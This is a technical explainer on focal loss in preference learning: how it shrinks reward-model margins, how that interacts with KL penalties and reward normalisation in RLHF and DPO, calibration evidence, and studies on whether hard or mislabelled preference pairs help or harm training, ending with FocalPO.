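| Share preferring the chosen response (η) | True margin | Focal margin (γ = 2) | Focal p | True ÷ focal margin |
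|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 2.68 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 2.68 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 2.68 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 2.68 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.71 | 0.85 | 2.69 |

The shrinkage is almost the same for weak and strong preferences, so in this idealised case focal loss acts much like a temperature, a constant that rescales every margin. Near a tie, margins shrink by a factor of γ + (1 + 0.31γ)/(1 + 0.69γ), which is 1.8 for γ = 1, 2.7 for γ = 2 and 3.6 for γ = 3.

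Komisarenko and Kull reached the same conclusion for two-class problems in general. They proved that the factor lies between γ + 1 − ½ log(γ+1) and γ + 1, which is 2.45 to 3 for γ = 2. When they fitted the factor numerically, the best single value gave probabilities within 0.001 of the exact correction. Their rule of thumb for the factor is 0.95γ + 0.85, slightly above the values calculated here.

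The amount of shrinkage depends on whether the training code treats the focal factor as a constant. If it does, the weight is (1−p)^(γ+1), and the ratio w(−m)/w(m) is exactly e^((γ+1)m). The learned margin then settles at the true margin divided by γ + 1, which is one third of the true margin when γ = 2.

AdaJudge's milder settings, with γ between 0.5 and 0.9, would shrink the margin by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.7. Its temperatures of 1.2 and 1.3 partly offset this, because the scores must differ more to reach the same p. Together, and ignoring the other terms in its loss, they would shrink the margin by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

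Unlike a temperature, the InternLM2 factor understates strong preferences and exaggerates weak ones if the code differentiates it as written. With γ = 2, the same calculation gives p = 0.80 for η = 0.9, p = 0.70 for η = 0.7, and p = 0.65 for η = 0.6. When raters split evenly, the expected loss is lowest at p = 0.61 or p = 0.39, not at 0.5, because the large weight just above a tie pushes the margin away from zero.

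### Why ranking accuracy misses this

Ranking accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin. Dividing every reward by 2.7 changes no signs, so it can't change a model's RewardBench accuracy. So the near-equal results for focal loss and the temperature loss in the Skywork comparison don't show how large the rewards were. The shrinkage also doesn't change which answer a developer keeps after sampling several and choosing the one with the highest reward.

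It does matter in reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model. Lambert derives the best possible policy for this objective, where a policy is the language model viewed as a way of choosing responses. Its probability of giving a response y is proportional to

reference probability of y × exp(r(y)/β)

where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Only the ratio r/β appears, so dividing the rewards by 2.7 has the same effect as multiplying β by 2.7.

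For example, suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, the true reward margin between them is 2.20 and β is 1. With rewards from the ordinary loss, the best policy gives the better answer 90% of the time. With focal rewards, the margin is 0.82 and this falls to 69%. Reducing β from 1 to 0.37 would bring it back to 90%.

The same reasoning applies to DPO, where the margin is β times a difference in log-probability changes. If a focal factor shrinks the best margin by a factor of 2.7, that difference also shrinks by a factor of 2.7. DPO with β = 0.1 and a focal factor with γ = 2 would therefore end up near ordinary DPO with β = 0.27.

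A stronger penalty can help, because reward models are imperfect and a policy that moves too far towards a flawed reward can deteriorate. But researchers who compare a focal reward model with an ordinary one at the same β are also comparing two effective penalty strengths. If the focal model's policy is better, the extra restraint might be the reason, and if it is worse, it might only need a smaller β. A fair test would tune β separately for each reward model or put the rewards on a common scale.

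Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give another reason to look beyond accuracy. When a policy's likely responses all receive similar rewards, the reward variance is low, so the gradient is small and training is slow, however accurately the reward model ranks the responses. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Dividing rewards by 2.7 divides their variance by about 7, which roughly doubles this bound.

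They also tested the idea by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models. One ranked every pair correctly but separated the responses poorly, with a reward variance of 0.11. The others had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 but ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. With a high-quality reward model standing in for the true reward, the true reward rose significantly more slowly under the perfectly accurate model than under less accurate ones.

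Razin and colleagues put all the rewards on the same scale before training, which would have removed nearly all of the shrinkage that focal loss causes. The accurate model's rewards had low variance because of how it spaced the responses' scores, not because the scores were uniformly small. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy is an incomplete measure of a reward model, but it doesn't show that a focal factor slows reinforcement learning.

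### When normalisation removes the effect

Scaling all the rewards by the same factor has no effect if the algorithm divides them by their spread before weighing them against the penalty. Standard GRPO does this when it computes advantages, so rewards of 0 and 2.20 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 0.82. It then adds the penalty to the loss separately, as Lambert describes, so the scaling doesn't change the balance between reward and penalty.

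PPO also normalises, but usually too late to correct the reward's size relative to the penalty. Lambert's example code subtracts the penalty from the reward, computes the advantages from the result and only then rescales them. Rescaling multiplies the reward and the penalty by the same factor, so a reward that began 2.7 times smaller relative to the penalty stays that way. Normalising the reward model's scores before subtracting the penalty would avoid this.

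Dr. GRPO and RLOO, two methods related to GRPO, do not divide by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the group average, and RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. In both, smaller rewards lead to smaller advantages, so the penalty becomes relatively stronger unless the developer rescales the rewards first.

| Method | Treatment of rewards | Does uniform shrinkage strengthen the penalty? |
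|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Divides by the group's standard deviation, then adds the penalty to the loss | No |
| PPO, as commonly implemented | Subtracts the penalty, then normalises the advantages | Yes |
| Dr. GRPO | Subtracts the group average only | Yes |
| RLOO | Subtracts the average of the other answers only | Yes |
| Any of these, with reward scores normalised beforehand | Divides the scores by their overall spread first | No |

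### Recovering the true probabilities

Charoenphakdee and colleagues also found a formula that undoes the distortion. Define

φ(v) = (1−v)^γ − γ(1−v)^(γ−1) v log v

For two options, the true probability is

η = [p/φ(p)] / [p/φ(p) + (1−p)/φ(1−p)]

This is the balance equation derived above, solved for η, and it is equivalent to w(−m) / (w(m) + w(−m)). With γ = 2 and p = 0.694, φ(p) is 0.249 and φ(1−p) is 0.985. The terms p/φ(p) and (1−p)/φ(1−p) are then 2.79 and 0.31, so the corrected probability is 2.79 / (2.79 + 0.31) = 0.90. The correction needs no extra data, has no parameters to fit and never changes which option ranks higher.

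Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested the correction formula on an artificial three-class problem whose true probabilities they knew. Small networks trained with focal loss chose the right class but gave it too low a probability. The formula removed almost all of this error, whereas a fitted temperature left much of it. With two classes, a temperature should do nearly as well, because the correction is close to a constant factor.

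The formula corrects one pair at a time, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each response. Suppose that raters prefer A to B by 9 to 1 and B to C by 9 to 1, and that the Bradley–Terry model holds, so they prefer A to C by 81 to 1. The best focal margins are 0.82, 0.82 and 1.63. No three scores can differ by exactly these amounts, because the first two margins add up to 1.64 rather than 1.63. This discrepancy is so small that multiplying every score by 2.7 is a good substitute for the exact correction at this γ.

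### Why focal loss can still improve calibration

The theory seems to conflict with a well-known experimental result. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) reported that focal loss made the probabilities of image and text classifiers more trustworthy. The paper measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. For a ResNet-50 network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the error fell from 17.5% with cross-entropy to 5.1% with focal loss at γ = 3.

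This is because the networks were already overconfident. Each training image has a single label, so cross-entropy keeps falling as its predicted probability approaches 1, even after the network classifies every training image correctly. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the network's weights kept growing late in training, which made it more confident in its mistakes on new images as well. Focal loss reduces the gradient once an example becomes easy, so the weights grow less.

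They also showed that focal loss is an upper bound on an objective that favors less concentrated predictions, with γ setting how strongly. Stopping cross-entropy training early was a worse remedy because it improved calibration but raised the classification error considerably.

Focal loss lowers a network's confidence, which counteracts the overconfidence caused by overfitting. Komisarenko and Kull estimate that a network trained with cross-entropy typically needs its raw scores divided by 2 to 2.5 before its confidence matches its accuracy on new data, and that focal loss at common settings shrinks the scores by about the same factor during training. The two errors therefore roughly cancel.

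If this account is right, too much focusing should produce underconfidence. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a similar ten-class dataset, the divisor that gave the best calibration was 1.72 for cross-entropy, 1.13 for γ = 1, 0.77 for γ = 3 and 0.44 for γ = 7. A divisor below 1 means the scores were too small. Accuracy also fell, from 95.0% with cross-entropy to 93.1% with γ = 7.

The only two-class task that Mukhoti and colleagues tested is the closest to preference pairs and shows the danger more directly. On a dataset of positive and negative sentences, focal loss with γ = 3 raised the calibration error from 7.4% with cross-entropy to 16.1%. The cross-entropy model was only mildly overconfident, with a best divisor of 1.8. Focal loss at γ = 3 should shrink two-class margins by a factor of 3.6, which predicts a new best divisor of 1.8/3.6 = 0.5, the same value they found. This is a single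 task, but the match suggests the idealised calculation can be accurate for a real network.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues similarly found that the best γ for calibration depends on the size of the network and the amount of training data. On CIFAR-10, it was 0 for a small network, 1 for a medium one, 2 for a large one, and 3 for the large network trained on only a tenth of the data. Larger networks and smaller datasets encourage overconfidence, so focal loss has more to correct. On most of 30 further datasets, focal loss gave worse calibration than cross-entropy.

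Even a carefully chosen γ is a compromise when it applies to all confidence levels. *AdaFocal* (2022) reports that, for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the best γ differed across confidence ranges.

None of these experiments involved a reward model. A focal factor could make a reward model's probabilities better or worse, depending on how overconfident the model would have been without it. Developers can check an ordinary model's overconfidence by finding the divisor that best fits its scores to held-out preference pairs. If the model is overconfident, dividing its scores by that number after training is simpler than using focal loss and leaves the ranking unchanged.

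### Limited data and limited models

The derivation assumed that many people rate each pair. If a pair has only one label, η in the training data is 1, and both losses are lowest at an infinite margin. Mukhoti and colleagues note that focal loss does lead to the target probabilities in this case. A reward model large enough to memorise every label would therefore have no finite optimal margin. A model that can't memorise the labels has to treat similar pairs alike, and the mix of labels among those pairs takes the place of η.

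Focal loss would probably keep the margins smaller even with memorisation. Suppose training moves a pair's margin directly, at a speed equal to its gradient weight. For a large margin m, the ordinary weight is about e^(−m), so the margin grows like log t, where t is training time. The focal weight with γ = 2 is about 3e^(−3m), so the margin grows only like ⅓ log t. The shrinkage therefore approaches a factor of 3. In this case it comes from slower learning rather than a different optimum, so it depends on when training stops.

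The correction formula assumes that training has reached the optimum, so it is less reliable when it hasn't. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that the formula greatly improved calibration on SVHN, a large set of photographs of house numbers, but made it worse on CIFAR-10 under standard training. The formula was less effective with larger networks or smaller datasets. Because it raises confidence, it makes calibration worse when a network is already overconfident.

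The guarantee about ranking can also fail when the model has limited capacity. The theorem assumes that the model can choose the best probability for each input separately. A real reward model uses the same parameters for all pairs, so improving one ranking may worsen another, and the focal factor changes which pairs count most when they conflict. Two losses with the same ideal ranking can therefore produce models with different accuracy.

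A very large γ could also stall training before the reward model learns to rank pairs. Mukhoti and colleagues warn that at γ = 7 or more the gradient nearly vanishes when p is only about 0.5, and a new reward model starts with most pairs near that value.

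## How is difficulty measured, and do models learn from the hardest pairs?

A model can give a preference pair a low p because the difference between the responses is subtle, because it lacks the knowledge to judge them, or because the label is wrong. Extra weight can help only in the first two cases, and only if the model can learn from the pair.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that DPO produced better chat models when they removed the hardest 40% to 50% of pairs, the ones a focal factor would emphasise. They concluded that those pairs exceed the model's capacity. Wrong or arbitrary labels would explain much of their data equally well, and a later re-run of their method had mixed results.

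### Measures of difficulty

The current model's p is the measure of difficulty that needs the least extra computation, because the loss already uses it, and it changes at every step. In DPO, p is uninformative at first. The model begins as a copy of the reference model, so every margin is zero, every p is 0.5, and a focal factor scales all pairs equally. Later in training, p can partly separate subtle pairs from mislabelled ones, since an accurate model should give close calls a p near 0.5 and reversed labels a p near 0. But a model that is wrong about a correctly labelled pair also gives it a low p. With enough passes through the data, the model can also memorise a wrong label, which raises p and hides the error.

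A second measure of difficulty is the gap between the scores that an outside judge or reward model gives the two responses. UltraFeedback, a widely used set of about 61,000 pairs, includes ratings from language models, so the gap can be calculated without further scoring. In other datasets, every response must first be scored. A small gap suggests that the two responses are close in quality. If the labels come from the same ratings, however, the chosen response always has the higher score, so the gap cannot reveal a wrong label. An independent reward model can score the rejected response higher, but those scores may themselves be wrong.

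Ratings are also hard to calibrate. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* that annotators who agree on the better response may still give inconsistent scores. They propose asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger instead. Methods that use score gaps often favour easy pairs, the opposite of what a focal factor does. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes Ada-DPO, which gives ambiguous pairs smaller weights, and Curri-DPO, which trains on pairs with large gaps before those with small gaps.

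Agreement among human raters is the best way to tell a subtle pair from a mislabelled one. If nine out of ten raters reject a label, it is probably wrong, and if they split evenly, the pair is a close call or a matter of taste. Raters can share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, but the main obstacle is the cost of collecting several ratings per pair. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, note that the vast majority of datasets have one rater per pair or release only the majority label.

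Gao and colleagues use two measures that depend on pairs held out of training. One, the *learned step*, is the earliest training step after which a pair's DPO margin stays above 0.4, which corresponds to p of about 0.60. Finding it requires testing the held-out pairs after every update. The learned step can't be used to separate subtle pairs from mislabelled ones, because either kind may never reach the threshold.

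The *validation loss* is −log p, computed with a model that did not train on the pair. Gao and colleagues split the data randomly in half, train a model on each half and score the pairs in the other half. They do this three times, which takes six training runs on half the data, and average each pair's three losses. A loss near log 2, or 0.69, means the models rated the two responses about equally, and a higher loss means they rated the rejected response higher. The validation loss could help to find wrong labels, but it doesn't show on its own whether the label or the models are wrong.

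| Measure | Extra cost | When updated | Can it separate subtle from mislabelled pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model's p | None | Every step | Partly, once the model is accurate and before it memorises labels |
| Outside score gap | None if ratings exist, otherwise a scoring pass | Once, before training | Partly, if the scores are independent of the labels |
| Rater agreement | Several human labels per pair | Once, when people label the data | Usually, unless the raters share a bias |
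| Learned step | Tests on held-out pairs throughout training | Once, after a full run | No |
| Validation loss | Six training runs on half the data | Once, before the main run | Partly, but it can't show whether the label or the models are wrong |

These measures don't always match. Gao and colleagues divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult by validation loss and compared their response lengths, reward-model margins and GPT-4 rating gaps. The difficult pairs tended to have longer responses and more negative reward margins, but the three groups overlapped so much that none of these features could replace validation loss. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear correlation between rating gaps and validation loss. Both findings can be true if the averages differ while many individual pairs go against the trend. Evidence about pairs with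 small rating gaps may therefore not apply to a focal factor, which depends on p. Validation loss is the closest substitute, because it is the same function of p with the effect of memorisation removed.

### DPO seldom corrects a wrong ranking

Chen and colleagues found that preference training rarely corrects pairs that the model initially ranks wrongly. They count a pair as correctly ranked if the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. DPO's p depends instead on how much those probabilities have changed since the start of training, so p can rise well above 0.5 while the rejected response remains more likely.

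By this standard, most of the preference-trained models they tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. Using data with several raters per pair, they also calculated the accuracy each model would reach if training optimised its objective perfectly. Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open chat model, scored 42%, while its ideal accuracy had a median of 99% over a range of β values. Its score was low partly because chosen responses are usually longer, and longer texts have lower total probabilities. With probabilities normalised for length, Zephyr scored 54% and its ideal accuracy was 98%.

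Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B with DPO on Anthropic's human preference data, using three random seeds for each. In the Pythia run that they present in detail, they followed 1,000 training pairs over five passes through the data. When the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model initially ranked wrongly. Training had mostly increased the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. Poor generalisation can't explain the slow improvement, because the model was training on these pairs.

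Chen and colleagues blame the DPO objective and its dependence on the reference model. Let c be the rejected response's log-probability minus the chosen response's, both under the reference model. A positive c means that the pair starts out wrongly ranked. DPO's margin can be written as

m = β × (current log-probability advantage of the chosen response + c)

The ranking is correct when that advantage is at least zero, so the margin must reach βc. Equivalently, the loss must fall to −log σ(βc) or lower.

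Suppose β is 0.1 and c is 20, which requires a difference of only 0.1 per token over 200 tokens. The ranking flips when the margin reaches 2. At that point p is 0.88, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13. The ordinary gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, about a quarter of its initial value, even though the model hasn't yet corrected the pair.

A focal factor based on DPO's p would make this worse. With γ = 2, the weight at the same point is 0.005, because the pair counts as easy. The focal factor also shrinks the best margin, which fell from 2.20 to 0.82 in the previous section's example of raters split 9 to 1. A margin of 2.20 is enough to correct this pair, but 0.82 is not. So a factor meant to concentrate training on misranked pairs could leave more of them misranked, as Chen and colleagues use the term.

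They suggest using c to identify pairs that will be hard to learn. Because c is computed from reference probabilities that DPO already needs, this adds almost no computation, but c doesn't show whether a label is right. Among the pairs they inspected, the easy ones were much shorter than the hard ones and generally had less ambiguous labels.

The training experiment used a single dataset. Also, correcting more rankings doesn't necessarily produce a better model. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose together with the win rate (how often a judge prefers the model's responses to a baseline's). Once the model had moved far from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

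Chittepu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with margins based on the relative strength of preferences. Training data that represented weak and strong preferences equally gave the highest accuracy on test pairs, about eight points above the nearest baseline, but data that included strong preferences more often produced better responses. They warn that improving accuracy on weak preferences at the expense of strong ones can make a model's output worse. Focal weighting has the same risk, since weak preferences tend to have low p.

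### The Selective DPO experiments

Gao and colleagues first tested whether some pairs are consistently harder than others. They trained four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on ten different subsets of the data and recorded the learned steps of 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The models learned the pairs in a similar order in all 40 runs. For each model, the rank correlation between average learned step and average validation loss was between 0.92 and 0.93, so they used validation loss, which takes less compute to measure, for the remaining experiments.

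The high correlation shows that one measure can replace the other, as expected when both come from DPO margins on pairs outside the training set. The stable order shows that difficulty belongs largely to the pair rather than to randomness in one run, but it doesn't show what makes a pair difficult. For example, a wrong label will be difficult for any model trained on mostly correct labels, whatever the model's size or training subset.

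They then tested the effect of hard pairs on four models: Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used UltraFeedback and Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a smaller and cleaner dataset, with three seeds per setting. Each model trained in three ways:

- on all pairs in random order, as in ordinary DPO
- on all pairs, from the lowest validation loss to the highest
- on only the easiest pairs in random order (60% of Argilla or 50% of UltraFeedback)

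They measured quality by comparing each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. They used a reward model called ArmoRM to choose the winner.

With every model and both datasets, performance dropped when training reached the hard pairs. On UltraFeedback, the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall. Training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as the easy-to-hard order, so most of the benefit came from leaving out hard pairs. The hard pairs did more harm on UltraFeedback, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge contains mislabelled pairs.

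Their method, Selective DPO, ranks the pairs by validation loss, keeps the easiest share and trains on those pairs from easy to hard. Using half of UltraFeedback, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from ordinary DPO's 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B, this time with the benchmark's standard judge. The gains shrank to 12.0 and 6.7 points after AlpacaEval's correction for response length, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to produce longer responses.

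The reported AlpacaEval gain could be inflated because the share of data to keep, 50%, was chosen from the earlier curves, which used the same 805 prompts with a different judge. The paper also recommends AlpacaEval 2 for tuning the share in practice. Tuning on the same prompts can't explain the whole gain, because Selective DPO also improved results on Arena-Hard, a separate set of difficult prompts, from 10.4% to 17.0% for Mistral and from 15.9% to 24.1% for Llama.

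The evidence that model capacity matters comes mainly from comparing models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Argilla pairs in order of validation loss, with ten runs per size. They fitted a parabola to each model's win rates and took its peak as the best share of the data to train on, which was 64% for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model. They concluded that larger models can learn from pairs too difficult for smaller ones.

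### Too difficult, or badly labelled?

Gao and colleagues tested other explanations in three further experiments, all on Mistral-7B and Argilla. They reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, in case those labels were wrong. They mixed randomly chosen pairs into every batch, in case the hard pairs came from a different distribution and training on them alone made the model forget the easy ones. They also raised and lowered the learning rate. None of these changes prevented the decline.

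The mixing and learning-rate results make it less likely that the easy-to-hard order or a badly chosen step size caused the problem. The label test is much weaker evidence against wrong labels. Reversing every label in the hardest group reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the labels are wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversal would leave 70% wrong. The failed test is therefore evidence against most of the labels being wrong, but not against harm from a substantial minority of wrong labels. Reversal also can't help when the two responses are equally good, because neither order is right. The test used the cleaner of the two datasets, where wrong labels were less likely to be the cause.

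A more selective test on UltraFeedback, which reversed only the labels that ArmoRM identified as wrong, is better evidence for their view. Reversing those labels raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama, far less than Selective DPO did. Obviously reversed labels therefore seem to explain only a small part of the difference. But this conclusion depends on how well ArmoRM finds errors, and reversing labels doesn't help when the two responses are tied.

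The examples that Gao and colleagues print from Argilla suggest that both explanations are partly right. They looked at three pairs from each of three points in the ranking. Around the 60th percentile, where performance began to decline, the labels were correct and the tasks required skill, such as adding two large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. At the top of the ranking, they judged two of the three pairs to be mislabelled. In one, the prompt asks whether a sentence follows from a text and offers three options. The rejected response is "Yes," and the chosen response is an enthusiastic comment about how much fun the World Cup will be.

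In the three easiest pairs, the rejected response is written in a giggling, childlike voice, full of stage directions. A model that learns from such pairs to avoid that voice will give a low probability to a label that favours something similar, as this pair's label does. The low p therefore reflects a correct lesson from the other data, but a focal factor would give this pair nearly the largest weight available.

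The pattern across model sizes doesn't settle the matter either. A more capable model should be better at identifying wrong labels, so its ranking should concentrate them at the hard end, whereas a smaller model would scatter them among useful pairs. The larger model could then use more of the data before reaching the bad labels, even if capacity played no other role. Gao and colleagues also tested one model family on one small dataset and located each peak with a fitted curve.

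Some of the discarded pairs seem to teach useful skills. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all four models scored lower after Selective DPO than after ordinary DPO. Mistral's score fell the most, from 30.4% to 14.5%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to excluding mathematical pairs and partly to correct answers in the wrong format. When they kept 60% of the data instead of 50%, the score recovered to 28.6%, which suggests that the additional pairs were not beyond the model's capacity.

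Researchers also use nearly the same statistic to look for bad labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* uses Cleanlab, which ordinarily flags examples whose labels conflict with predictions from models that did not train on them. The paper reports potentially wrong preferences in data from every annotation source it examined. Gao and colleagues call pairs with high validation loss difficult, but these pairs fit much the same description, and a Cleanlab user would call them noisy. Neither interpretation is certain without an independent check of the label.

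### A mixed replication

Pang and colleagues re-ran Selective DPO as a baseline for their method, using the validation losses that Gao and colleagues had released for UltraFeedback. The table shows the AlpacaEval results from the original experiments and the re-run, with the length-controlled win rate followed by the raw one in each cell. The re-run used GPT-4.1 as the judge, so its scores are comparable with each other but not with the original ones.

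| Study | Starting model and data | Ordinary DPO (%) | Selective DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 15.1 / 12.5 | 27.1 / 28.9 |
| Original | Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 18.2 / 15.5 | 24.9 / 25.3 |
| Re-run | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 5.1 / 4.7 | 3.9 / 5.5 |
| Re-run | Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 9.4 / 16.8 | 8.9 / 30.4 |
| Re-run | Qwen-2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 2.4 / 3.6 | 3.1 / 5.6 |
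| Re-run | Llama-3-8B, Argilla | 2.9 / 12.2 | 3.6 / 5.2 |
| Re-run | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, data from an earlier study | 19.5 / 20.3 | 3.3 / 1.1 |

The large raw gain for Llama on UltraFeedback reappeared, but it vanished once the benchmark corrected for length, which suggests that much of it came from longer responses. There was no clear gain for Mistral. The standard errors were about 0.7 points for Mistral and between 1 and 2 for Llama, so several of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Arena-Hard scores barely changed for either model, in contrast to the original gains.

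The collapse of the Llama-3-8B-Instruct model looks more like a failed training run than a result about hard pairs, and Pang and colleagues don't explain it. They also had less reason to find the best settings for Selective DPO, because it competes with their own method. The re-run therefore weakens the case for Selective DPO but doesn't refute it.

Their own experiments nevertheless support the claim that hard pairs are bad for DPO. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap, took 5,000 pairs from each and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample. Results were best with the easiest group and worst with the hardest. The samples were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

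But Pang and colleagues argue that the problem is the objective, not the pairs. When two responses are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, including the chosen one. Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the easier pairs. It then trains on the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps by making the chosen response more likely, without comparing it with the rejected one. This raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate to 14.4% and did better than dropping those pairs or continuing to train on them with DPO.

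If the model can improve by imitating the chosen responses, those responses are within its capacity. Imitation also works when the preference label is arbitrary, since either of two good responses is worth copying. A focal factor instead keeps the comparison in such a pair and gives it more weight.

MixDPO is fragile, though. With Llama-3-8B, it scored lower than ordinary DPO on both reported Arena-Hard measures. Doubling the gap below which a pair counts as hard, from 0.5 to 1, cut the length-controlled score from 14.4% to 6.5%. Swapping the hardest tenth of pairs with the next-hardest tenth cut it to 8.7%, which Pang and colleagues present as a sign of robustness even though it is slightly below ordinary DPO's score.

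### A result in the opposite direction

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, found that the hardest tenth of a dataset was better for training than a random tenth, and often as good as the whole dataset. They measured difficulty with an outside model that was already preference-trained. For each pair, they calculated the DPO margin between that model and its own reference, then kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. Scoring takes four forward passes per pair but no additional training runs if a suitable model already exists.

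An 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO on the hardest tenth of UltraFeedback had a length-controlled win rate of 18.4%, compared with 18.4% for all the data and 17.5% for a random tenth. On the Skywork preference data, the win rate was 20.6% with the hardest tenth, 18.1% with all the data and 19.6% with a random tenth. The hardest tenth of Skywork therefore gained 2.5 points over the full data, but 1.5 of those points came from using less data rather than from choosing hard pairs.

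The same selection was less successful for reward models. Training on the hardest tenth of the Skywork data instead of the full set raised accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard category from 68.9% to 77.9%, but lowered Reasoning from 83.5% to 61.4% and the overall score from 78.1% to 75.9%. A model trained on a random tenth scored 63.4% on Reasoning, so most of that loss came from using less data. For three of the four datasets, training on the full set gave a higher overall score than training on the selected subset.

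Qi and colleagues justify their choice by arguing that pairs with a margin near zero produce the strongest gradients. They recognise that negative margins produce a larger gradient weight but set them aside as undesirable, even though their selection rule takes the most negative margins first. It therefore selects pairs that the outside model misranks, followed by close calls. If most of the labels on these pairs were wrong, training on them should have produced a poor model, but it did not. This is some evidence that hard pairs can be useful, at least when a different model is used to measure difficulty.

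The choice of model used to measure difficulty seems to matter little. When Qi and colleagues repeated the Skywork selection with margins from Gemma 2 and Tulu 3 models, overall reward-model accuracy stayed within about one point. But Gao and colleagues found that a 7B model learned less well from a difficulty ordering produced by 3B models than from its own.

The two studies are hard to reconcile because they differ in the starting model, the measure of difficulty and the share of data. Qi and colleagues include a baseline called SDPO, which they attribute to Gao and colleagues, and it did worse than their own method. But they describe SDPO as selecting pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which is not how Selective DPO works, so SDPO's low scores can't be taken as a failed replication.

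### Finding the wrong labels

If some hard pairs are useful and others have bad labels, a training method needs a way to separate them. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is correct and reduces the weight of doubtful pairs. In one of its examples, from UltraFeedback-based data, the prompt asks for only a single number between 1 and 14. The chosen response starts with the right number, then adds a long series of further problems and solutions, many of them wrong. The method estimated a probability of about 0.04 that this label was correct. If DPO's p for the pair were equally low, a focal factor with γ = 2 would give it a weight of 1.12, almost the maximum.

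Some pairs are hard even when the annotator makes no mistake, because one response is better on one aspect of quality and worse on another. The overall label then depends on how someone weighs those aspects. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) varied the amount of conflict between ratings of separate aspects. As the conflict increased, DPO on the full dataset became much worse, while training on data filtered by these ratings gave steady results. The filter needs several ratings per response, but it detects a kind of difficulty that neither p nor a single overall score can reveal.

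Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, show that the model's own margin may be enough if it is calibrated and treated as evidence about the label. Their method then trains on the pair as labelled, reverses it or treats it as a tie. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, its responses beat those of ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. Cho and colleagues also deliberately added reversed labels and ties, and report that the method could distinguish reversed pairs from those with only a weak preference.

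A model that is confidently wrong could reverse a correct label and reinforce its own mistake. Cho and colleagues tested for this and report that the sorting remained stable.

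## Why does FocalPO give hard pairs less weight?

FocalPO starts from the finding that DPO seldom corrects misranked pairs. If that is right, the large gradients DPO gives those pairs are mostly wasted. FocalPO therefore shifts the training signal towards pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The shift is slight in the published setting, where a pair at p = 0.1 still gets about seven times the weight of a pair at p = 0.9, compared with nine times under ordinary DPO.

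### Reversing the factor

The original focal factor, (1−p)^γ, shrinks as p rises. Changing the sign of the exponent gives (1−p)^(−γ), which grows as p rises and so favours easy pairs. Liu and colleagues then replace this expression with p^γ, which also grows with p:

FocalPO loss = −p^γ log p

Here p is DPO's preference probability, and γ = 0 gives the ordinary DPO loss. Replacing (1−p)^(−γ) with p^γ helps in practice because the first grows without limit as p approaches 1, while the second never exceeds 1.

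The approximation works at the published γ of 0.05 because any factor raised to such a small power is close to 1. Both factors give a pair at p = 0.9 more weight than a pair at p = 0.1, by the same ratio of 9^γ, which is 1.12 at this γ. The first factor divided by the second is [p(1−p)]^(−γ), which equals 1.07 at a tie and 1.13 at p = 0.1 or 0.9. A constant ratio would only rescale the loss, and this one varies by about 5% over that range, so the two factors are nearly interchangeable there. The ratio reaches 1.26 at p = 0.01 or 0.99. With γ = 1 the approximation fails, since the ratio is 4 at a tie and about 100 at p = 0.01 or 0.99.

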